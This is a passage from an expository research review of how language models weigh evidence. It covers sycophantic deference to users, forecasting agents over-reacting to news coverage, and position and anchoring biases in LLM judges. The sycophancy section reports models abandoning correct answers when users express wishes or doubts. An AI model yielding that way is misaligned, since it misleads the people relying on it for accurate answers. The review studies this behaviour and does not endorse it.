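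Even complete overlap would not show why models defer. The shared weights might handle a general step that carries an option named in the prompt through to the answer, and approval training might increase deference by strengthening that step. *Many Biases, One Circuit* describes a mechanism of this kind that forms in pretraining and that later training adjusts. The weight experiment is therefore better evidence about the side effects of reducing deference than about what causes it.

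One result from the same experiments favours the approval account. Some prompts expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I really want the answer to be B". Wanting an answer does not make it more likely to be right, so a model that was only weighing evidence should respond much less to a wish than to a belief.

| Model and questions | Changed after a belief or doubt | Changed after a wish |
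| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two familiar datasets | 57.4% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new dataset | 58.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two familiar datasets | 51.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, new dataset | 52.4% | 82.6% |

The comparison is rough, because the figures pool several wordings. A model may also take "I'd be pleased if you said B" as a request and obey it. But the updating account does not explain well why wishes sway models at least as much as beliefs do. The results fit a mixture of the two accounts better than either alone, in which models follow claims in general and give extra weight to what the user wants.

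The updating account also covers only factual questions. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on emotional validation.

### Resisting users and accepting good evidence

A model that resists users may also resist good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user, and how often they adopted one suggested by a source described as trustworthy. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct.

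| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 adopted the credible source's answer only 6 percentage points more often than the user's, while Sonnet 5 had a gap of 20 points. A test of sycophancy alone would not measure this difference and would rank Opus 5 far ahead. Sonnet 5 is not clearly better, because half of the claims were false and it accepted nearly all of the false claims from the source. A good reasoner would accept more of the corrections and fewer of the false claims, but these figures average over both.

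Opus 5 may just hold its answers more firmly, whoever disagrees. The researchers therefore also compared each model with and without system prompts and other simple remedies for sycophancy. Remedies that made models adopt the user's answers less often also made them adopt the source's less often. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

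Two kinds of yielding can be highly correlated even if a remedy reduces one much more than the other. A system prompt instructing Llama 3.1 8B to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing cut yielding to wishes from 57.7% to 4.3% and to stated beliefs or doubts from 57.4% to 21.8%, but yielding to users who claimed to have a reason fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%. This shows some ability to distinguish claimed reasons from mere wishes and opinions, though the claimed reasons were empty, such as "I reasoned that B follows from the key fact in the question". The prompt also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge exam from 57% to 36%.

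Other measures of sycophancy need the same second test. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used prompts in which users expressed different attitudes to 349 factual claims, excluding any prompts that contained new evidence. The score is 100 times the slope from regressing the model's expressed log-odds on the user's. In conversation, current flagship models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19.

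A score of zero is close to ideal here, because a user's attitude to a well-studied question is almost no evidence about the answer. But a model that ignored all evidence would also score zero. The exact scores are also uncertain. Two models wrote the conversational prompts, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one of them than on those written by the other.

*FIGS* (2026) reports that a system prompt asking for factual answers made all eight models tested less sycophantic but also colder. With the prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the test for coldness in 41.8% of conversations, up from 5.5%.

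### Room to reconsider

The October study told models to return only the letter of their answer, which may make the trade-off look worse than it is. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, let four small open models write a reply to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, the figures were 13.6% and 43.2%. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then:

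change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The objection therefore raises accuracy when the initial accuracy a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 76%. The model's initial accuracy was 66%, and the objection raised it by 5.7 points.

Much of that gain probably came from reasoning rather than from the objection, because the model had given its first answer without reasoning first. A fairer comparison would let the model reason at the same length after a neutral request to answer again.

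Lee also tested whether correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones depend on the same internal signal, by training a probe to distinguish wrong answers that a model corrected from wrong answers that it kept. Adding the probe to the model's initial confidence improved predictions of which right answers it would abandon when replies were short, but not when they were long. When Lee changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never abandoned a right answer, corrections also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, but that test allowed no reasoning.

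## Models as forecasters

A forecasting system takes a question with a deadline, such as "Will China unban Bitcoin by June 30?", and returns a probability. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, use a typical design, in which a language model:

1. writes search queries about the question;
2. receives news articles published before the forecast date;
3. rates each article's relevance and discards the weakest;
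4. summarises the rest;
5. reasons its way to a probability several times, after which the system takes the median.

The model updates in the last step, when it combines the articles with its prior, which is usually an estimate of how often similar events happen. If the system returns to the question a week later, it has to update again.

The model also has to identify which facts count under the question's rules. One agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) gave a 98% probability that a price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a reported high of $189.33. It then discovered that the rules counted only prices after the market opened for betting, so the reported high might not count, and it lowered its forecast to 58%, then 47%, and finally 45%.

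### How well the best systems forecast

By late 2026, the best systems were roughly as accurate as expert human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

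In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. This price is a strong prior. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it.

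### One headline against the crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast to measure how models change their forecasts in response to news. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. New comments on a question often follow an event, so they searched the news from the week before each comment and kept the item most similar to it. This gave 1,613 question-news pairs.

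Each model rated the likelihood of an event from 1 to 10, first as of the date the forecasting question opened, with no news, and then as of the date of a news item, with its headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's rating with the change in the human crowd's forecast between the same dates. They tested six open models, three of them trained to reason. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of late 2026.

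Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often move in the right direction but much too little. The evidence on direction depends on how they measured it. When they subtracted one rating from the other, the direction matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases, while random guessing among "up", "down" and "still" would match in 33%. When they asked the models directly which way the forecast should move, the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time.

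The rating scale may explain part of that gap. If the crowd moves from 60% to 65%, a model limited to whole numbers from 1 to 10 must either keep the same rating, which counts as the wrong direction, or move about twice as far as the crowd.

The evidence on the size of the models' shifts is weaker. A model's shift typically differed from the crowd's by 15 to 16 points, but the researchers squared the gaps, so this figure doesn't show whether models moved too far or too little. The two larger reasoning models strongly favoured "still" when asked for a direction, which is a better sign of caution.

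The crowd is also a doubtful benchmark, because the shift in its forecast reflects everything that has happened since the question opened, while the model is given only one headline. Suppose five equally strong, independent news items move the crowd's forecast from 30% to 60%. Together they multiply the odds by 3.5, so each multiplies them by about 1.28. An ideal reader who saw only the last item would move from 30% to 35.5%, less than a fifth of the crowd's shift.

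The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probability P before comparing it with the model's:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂(2P)))

A crowd forecast of 50% stays at 0.5, but a forecast of 100% becomes only 0.73. If the crowd and the model both rise from 50% to 90%, the crowd's shift counts as 20 points and the model's as about 40. This error makes models look too responsive to good news, while the single headline makes them look not responsive enough. The published averages don't show which effect is larger.

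Missing news does not seem to be the main problem, since supplying it did not improve agreement on direction. When the prompt listed every news item since the question opened, agreement fell from 35.3% to 32.4% in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 33.6% to 30.1% in the 8-billion one, and stayed at about 25% in the smallest. When asked directly for a direction, the 7-billion model also answered "up" more often in cases where the crowd had not moved, 278 times compared with 221 when it saw only the latest item.

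### More coverage, higher forecasts

Lu and Zhang compared forecasts with what happened, so their results don't depend on crowd forecasts. They used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, 15% of which had resolved Yes, and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. The system could retrieve only articles that a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date. The crawl date is a safer cutoff than the date printed on an article. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Hermes 3 8B, with and without news.

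Both models did worse with news. To see why, it helps to split the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = (average forecast − actual rate of Yes)² + variance of the errors

The first part is the penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. The last two columns below show the results of applying this formula to the published averages.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Penalty for overall level | Remainder |
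| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, news, warning and stricter filter | 39% | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |

The rise in the average forecast caused about nine-tenths of the harm for Qwen and all of it for Hermes. News slightly improved both models' ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones, but that gain was tiny compared with the general shift towards Yes. Market prices at the time scored 0.074.

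A bad prior can't explain this result, although it can make updates predictable even when the updating is sound. Qwen's average forecast without news was already more than twice the true rate, so good evidence should have lowered it, but the news raised it by 16 points.

The models seem to have treated coverage itself as evidence. Journalists write about ceasefires that may happen and companies that may fail, and they publish many of these stories whether or not the event follows. As a control, Lu and Zhang added five invented articles per question that gave equal weight to both sides. These raised Qwen's average forecast by another 3.6 points. (Most of the paper concerns planted false articles, which moved forecasts much further.)

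It could be reasonable for forecasts to rise somewhat with coverage, since newspapers write more about events that are close to happening. The average forecast rose from 20% when the system kept no articles to 46% when it kept three to five. The questions in these two groups probably differ, so the share that resolved Yes may have risen too. That can't explain the difference in the table, which compares forecasts on the same questions.

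The third row of the table shows a test of a remedy. The prompt told the model that most such questions resolve No, that coverage of a possibility doesn't make it likely, and that it should distrust speculative reports. The system also kept at most five articles instead of ten and set a higher bar for relevance. Together these changes undid nearly three-quarters of the harm, though the score was still worse than Qwen's without news. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the stricter filter. The no-news version also didn't get the warning, and being told that most questions resolve No might have improved its score too.

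### Five copies of one report

A model that counts copies of a report as separate evidence can become far too confident. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10%, and a report has a likelihood ratio of 3. The report raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/9, which is a probability of 25%. If five outlets print the same agency story, the probability should still be 25%. A model that treats them as five independent reports multiplies the prior odds by 3 five times, which gives odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%. Despite its title, *The Corroboration Illusion* doesn't directly test whether models make this mistake.

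Real coverage usually falls between these extremes, because journalists share some sources and have others of their own.

| Independent reports the five articles are worth | Correct posterior |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 96% |

Search makes the problem worse, since a tool that looks for text similar to the question will tend to return articles that are similar to each other. Lu and Zhang removed duplicates by web address, which would keep all five copies of a news agency story that ran on five sites.

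They also took the median of several forecasts, one made from each article and one made with no article, which kept the articles from reinforcing each other. Qwen's score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, but this was still far worse than its 0.159 without news. Much of the over-reaction therefore occurs even when Qwen reads one article at a time. The median also ignores real corroboration. If three independent reports each justify a forecast of 25% on their own, the median is 25%, but the correct forecast is 75%.

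Kevin Murphy found a related problem in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, where a model estimated the likelihoods and code did the updating. The model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The code then multiplied the total log likelihood ratio by a discount factor, with 0 meaning that the system ignored the search results. On 80 questions, the best factor was between 0 and 0.35, depending on what other information the model was given.

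Double counting is one possible reason for such heavy discounts, but probably not the main one. When the model judged each result using the whole search history, which should reduce double counting, the best discount factor was still 0. Noisy ratings would explain that better.

A fixed discount also can't be right for every case. A discount of 0.35 would raise 10% to 43% after five copies of the report in the example, which is too high, but only to 14% after a single report, which is too low.

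### Rumours and recent headlines

Larger models can be misled by news too. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from early 2025, with and without up to ten news snippets. These are the shares of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models:

| Category | Without news | With news |
| --- | --- | --- |
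| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

With only 25 questions per category, many of these differences could be due to chance. Across all categories, GPT-5 improved from 63% to 66% with news, while the other three models got 2 to 4 points worse.

Some of the paper's Brier scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of geopolitics questions correctly without news. If its probabilities agreed with its answers, its Brier score could be at most 0.34, but the paper reports 0.40. The prompt used the word "confidence", so some models may have given their confidence in a "No" answer where the formula uses the probability of "Yes".

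One model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, and it answered No with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it answered Yes with 65% confidence. The tariffs never reached that level. The model had treated talk of a policy almost as if the policy had been adopted, an error Karkar and Chopra call rumour overweighting.

They attribute another error to recency. After reading about record highs, a model raised its probability that the S&P 500 would close above 6050 from 34% to 54%. The increase isn't clearly a mistake, because the index was close to 6000 and one wrong outcome can't show that 54% was unreasonable.

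In a third case, the question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model changed its answer to fit the trucking show, an error that correcting the size of its updates would not fix.

### Caution relative to markets

The evidence for under-reaction in larger models comes mostly from comparisons with prediction markets. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025) ran a live benchmark, Prophet Arena, on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news and the current market prices. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

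Yang and colleagues found that models' probabilities were usually lower than market prices. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when the market price implied near certainty. The researchers describe this as conservatism and attribute it to the news sources in the prompt.

However, the plots cover only bets that resolved Yes, which favors high forecasts. Suppose ten events each have an 80% chance of happening, the market puts each at 95%, and a model puts each at 80%. About eight will happen, and on those eight the model will look too cautious, even though 80% was the correct probability. Some of the models' caution in the plots may have been justified too. All five models that the researchers highlight were better calibrated than the market.

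The models did fall behind as events drew near. Several beat the market at long range, but the market was more accurate in the last hours. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) found a similar pattern with twelve models that could search for dated information. Between the early and late stages of an event, the models' average Brier score fell by about 10%, from 0.670 to 0.606, and the market's by 27%, from 0.597 to 0.438. (Scores on this benchmark run higher than those above, so only the changes are comparable.)

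This lag could come from a slow search as easily as from a weak response to evidence, since traders may know things that the search tool hasn't found. The models in *Forecast-Dojo* did respond to new evidence. Their scores improved by 0.071 between forecasts when there was the most new evidence, and by 0.007 when there was the least.

*FutureSim* (2026) gives clearer evidence of under-reaction. The researchers gave several agents the weakest agent's forecasts as a starting point and let them revise as events unfolded. Even much better agents stayed so close to these forecasts that they scored worse than if they had made no predictions. This resembles the extra confidence models place in answers they can see they have given. Agents don't always under-react, though. The researchers judged GPT-5.5's revisions to its forecast of who would become Nepal's prime minister appropriate to the evidence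 it cited.

### Too little on one report, too much on many

A model could under-react to single reports and over-react to many if it responded to every relevant item by about the same amount. Suppose each item doubles its odds, starting from a prior of 10%:

| Evidence | Correct posterior | Model's posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decisive report, likelihood ratio 20 | 69% | 18% |
| Five copies of a weak report, likelihood ratio 1.5 | 14% | 78% |

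On this account, the underlying fault is that the model doesn't distinguish strong evidence from weak, or new evidence from repeated. Making it more responsive to evidence would improve the first row and make the second even worse.

The account fits the EvolveCast models, which mostly left their forecasts unchanged after one headline and gave more false alarms after many. It fits Lu and Zhang's results less well, because Qwen's forecasts were too high even when it read one article at a time. But the two studies gave the models different material, and a bare headline gives a model much less information than a summary of an article it has just rated as relevant.

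Distrust may also justify some of the under-reaction. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that a reasoner who suspects a signal may be uninformative will under-react to surprises in every experiment. No form of distrust in its model produces over-reaction to surprises in every experiment. A language model that doubts a single headline may therefore be behaving sensibly, but doubt does little to justify a general tendency to over-react to news.

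Researchers could find out which error dominates without using a crowd or a market, by testing whether revisions predict mistakes:

outcome − forecast = a + b × revision

If b is negative, upward revisions tend to leave the forecast too high, so the forecaster over-reacts, and if b is positive, it under-reacts. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) ran this kind of regression on Qwen3-32B's forecasts of number series and found a negative b in all six conditions. In similar tasks, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that advanced large models' forecasts were largely rational, while smaller models made human-like errors. The second finding is a reason not to assume that the best current systems share the faults of 7-billion-parameter models, although number series contain no rumours or copied stories.

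### Keeping a written belief

Most search agents add each new result to a growing context. Murphy's agent also writes down a belief state, which contains its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. It revises this record at each of up to ten steps, and the final forecast averages five separate runs.

Murphy tested the agent with and without the belief state on 400 ForecastBench questions, half from markets and half from data series such as share prices. The scores use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better.

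| Model | Change on market questions | Change on data questions | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.3 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Murphy doesn't know why the belief state helped the Gemini models and not GPT-5.4. The belief state also made the Gemini models more consistent. On market questions, the typical spread between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 9.4 points to 3.0, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly.

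The belief state may have worked partly by keeping forecasts near the market price, which the prompt supplied. Market prices alone scored 81.5 on these questions. Without a belief state, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4, so their research made their forecasts worse than the price they were given. With a belief state, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 83.1. Staying close to the price would explain why the gains were small on data questions, which had no market price. It can't be the whole explanation, because both Gemini models scored higher than they would have by copying the price.

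The written belief state also beat explicit Bayesian updating. On the 80 questions where Murphy used rated likelihoods, the belief state scored 70.4, the best version of Bayesian updating scored 65.7, and the prior alone scored 63.1. In another test, an agent that kept only its latest belief state and search result scored 75.1, while one that kept its whole history scored 72.7. That difference could be chance, but it suggests that the agent lost little by discarding older results.

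An agent with a belief state doesn't always update in an orderly way. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50%, dropped to 5% after a first search, and jumped to 65% after learning of the presidential order renaming the gulf. It stayed at 65% for seven more steps, then cut its forecast to 28% when it submitted its answer. It made this cut without any new search results, because it connected two facts it had already seen, that the site used static map images and that somebody would have to redraw them by hand. The site didn't make the change in time. The other four runs overlooked the problem with the maps, and the average forecast was 57%.

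## Models as judges of other models' answers

An LLM judge weighs other models' answers, much as a forecasting model weighs news articles. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or, in some set-ups, declares a tie. In scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a number, often using a rubric that lists the criteria or describes what each score means.

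Developers use LLM judges because human ratings are slow and expensive. Leaderboards rank models by how often a judge prefers their answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that judges also supply rewards in training and pick the best of several drafts. A judge's bias can therefore spread to the models trained on its verdicts.

If an experimenter randomizes which answer comes first, the order is not evidence of quality. Swapping the answers should therefore not change the verdict, except by chance.

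### Position bias and its two measures

Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. To detect it, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders. Let f be the share of pairs where the first slot wins both times, and s the share where the second slot does. If the judge never declares a tie, then:

net preference for the first slot = f − s

share of verdicts that survive the swap = 1 − (f + s)

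Choosing the judge with the smallest net preference can mean choosing the less reliable one. A judge with f and s both at 20% has no net preference, but 40% of its verdicts flip. A judge with f at 10% and s at zero has a net preference of 10 points, but only 10% of its verdicts flip.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measured both quantities for twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Each judge compared the answers on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could declare a tie. These are the results for five of the judges, with net preference on a scale from −100 to 100:

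| Judge | Net preference for first slot | First slot wins both times | Second slot wins both times | Verdicts kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | −1 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −7 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 14 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

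Qwen3 32B has almost no net preference for either position, but when the answers are swapped it keeps its verdict about as rarely as GPT-4o mini, which clearly favours the answer shown first. In most of its changed verdicts (21% of all comparisons), Qwen3 32B named a winner in one order and a tie in the other. So it often could not reliably tell whether either answer was better. The human annotators called 72% of the truthfulness comparisons ties, and the model judges did so much less often.

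The direction of a model's bias can change from one task to another. GPT-4o mini leaned towards the first slot in PRIMEAPE, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that on summaries of news articles it chose the second slot in both orders for 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders for 27. A correction fitted on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

### How often verdicts flip

Feng and colleagues developed SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. On 1,120 pairs, swapping the order of the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

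Chance alone can't explain the Llama figure. Suppose a judge doesn't favor either slot and, for a given pair, picks one answer with probability x, the other with probability y and a tie with probability t. It gives the same verdict in both orders with probability x² + y² + t², which is at least a third. Chance can therefore account for inconsistency of up to 67%, and anything above that requires sensitivity to order.

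The main SAGE test covered thirteen judges and 650 questions, with six candidate answers to each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and judges were inconsistent on 7% to 28% of pairs. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, and judges were inconsistent on 25% to 57% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge in both versions. The figures for people were 14.5% and 33.2%, but different people judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

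*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also measured instability, by having GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its own majority verdict. The average was 2.9% for about half of the pairs and 23.6% for the rest.

The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the 13.6% figure. On a pair where 14% of verdicts go against the majority, it is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs that Yagubyan describes as identical, so the 13.6% combines randomness in the judges' sampling with position bias. Removing the sampling randomness cut the figure to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o mini favours the first position, but the answers it favoured were its own, which could partly explain the preference.

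A cleaner design sends the same prompt twice, then once more with the answers swapped. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did this with models that judge edited images. Qwen3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same and 60.9% after a swap, so most of the reversals after a swap came from the order. Repeating the prompt without a swap would not have revealed this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Qwen3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, although it chose the answer in the same position in 69% of its comparisons.

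### The newest judges

Position bias has nearly disappeared from some recent models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared how often judges changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places with how often they did so when the same prompt was repeated. The rate was at most 6 percentage points higher after a swap for five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For two judges from 2024, it was 37 and 21 points higher. The 2026 judges still changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the same prompt was repeated.

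The same paper tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. They cost far less than ordinary LLM judges, but all eight had a position bias, with up to 24 extra flips per 100 verdicts. Two of them are modified versions of Qwen3.8 27B, which had hardly any position bias as an ordinary judge. The ordinary judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which may have reduced their bias, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the modified models' extra training.

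Other results from 2026 are less reassuring. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare answers that contained advertising, and even the steadiest gave inconsistent verdicts on 24.4% of comparisons when the answers were swapped. That figure includes inconsistency due to chance. Norman and colleagues found that the typical judge flipped 9% of verdicts on a standard set of chat answers and 17% on harder questions about mathematics, code and reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were steadier on the harder set.

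### Why close pairs flip

A small order effect can reverse many verdicts if the answers are close in quality. Let q be the log-odds the judge would give the first answer if order had no effect, and let b be the boost from being first:

log-odds for the first answer = q + b

After the swap, the boost goes to the other answer, so the verdict flips only if q lies between −b and b. If b is 0.4, enough to turn 50% into 60%, the swap reverses exactly those verdicts where the judge would give a probability between 40% and 60% without the boost. The flip rate therefore depends on how many pairs fall in that band as well as on the size of the bias. This may explain much of the gap between the easy and hard versions of SAGE, since the judges were the same in both.

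The typed decision models, whose probabilities are visible, fit this account. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, which included changes to order and other irrelevant details, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%.

The error is the boost b, which a count of flips doesn't measure. A judge that has to choose between two nearly equal answers can waver without making a serious mistake. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that produce most of the inconsistency are often the least important for recovering a ranking. That is reasonable for telling strong models from weak ones. But *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts on a leaderboard were least stable between models of similar quality, and buyers and developers often care about those small differences.

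### Judging in both orders

The standard remedy is to ask for a verdict in each order. If the judge gives probabilities, software can average them. In log-odds, the average for an answer is:

[(q + b) + (q − b)] / 2 = q

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both answer orders completely removes a constant position bias but doubles the computation. Lukassen and colleagues found that it changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and 3.8 percentage points. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested eighteen judges on 1,850 pairs and concluded that averaging makes verdicts more robust but does not make them more accurate. Small gains are expected because swapping the order mostly changes verdicts on close pairs, where the biased judge was already right about half the time.

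If the judge gives only verdicts, the usual rule is to declare a winner when it picks the same answer in both orders and a tie otherwise. This removes order-dependent winners but leaves many pairs undecided. In *WARP* (2026), the rule produced ties in 46% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4 and in up to 71% for DeepSeek V3.2, though some of those pairs may have been real ties.

Neither method corrects q itself. If the judge misreads both answers in the same way, it will be wrong in both orders, and the agreement will make its verdict look more reliable. Averaging two verdicts also doesn't remove chance. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 in 95% of cases on average, but that the less stable half of the pairs needed more than 50. The number needed rises very quickly as the judge's preference gets closer to even. If a judge prefers one answer 52% of the time,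 it takes roughly 1,700 verdicts to have a 95% chance that the majority favors that answer. It is more sensible to report a tie when a pair is that close.

Feng and colleagues had more success making judges consistent. They asked the judge to write its criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16%. They infer that judges otherwise apply different criteria to different pairs.

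### The order of a rubric

Position bias can also affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, because the rubric lists the scores in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a list describing the scores from 1 to 5, and rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Without position bias, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. gpt-oss-20b had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

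When a judge scores an answer on several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and the largest shift in the average score was 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Some of this could be a sensible response to context, because the context includes the scores the judge has already given, but the final set of scores shouldn't depend on which criterion came first.

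These shifts can change which answer wins. The researchers ranked four answers to each question by their average score over ten arrangements of the score list, and then by their average over ten readings in the usual order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the judge with the smallest net preference, it still differed on 21% to 38% of questions, much as in pairwise comparison. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores in a single order often leave several answers level.

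Telling the judge to ignore the order of the scores had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third. Averaging over a few different orders worked well for judges with a strong bias. Across all the judges, averaging over three orders improved agreement with human ratings 70% as much as averaging over ten did. Averaging ten readings in the same order improved it only 8% as much.

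### Earlier scores and other people's opinions

A judge's context often contains more than the answers. When a system sends a rejected draft back for revision, for example, the next prompt may include the old score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt called the answer a revision and gave a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this prompt. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

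The judges could not know that the earlier score was random, and a real low score would be evidence of a weak answer. However, a score of 1.0 should then lower their ratings much more than a score of 3.9. On a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its rating from 5.00 to 4.36 on average, and the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. On a summary, the size of the score did affect the rating. For the creative writing, GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted more to being told that an earlier attempt had failed than to the score itself.

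The researchers also had GPT-4.1 check 441 marketing messages that an older model had sorted into three categories. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the older model's errors when it could not see that model's labels and 11.3% when it could. For messages the older model had sorted correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label, and it changed 17 of its 167 correct verdicts to match.

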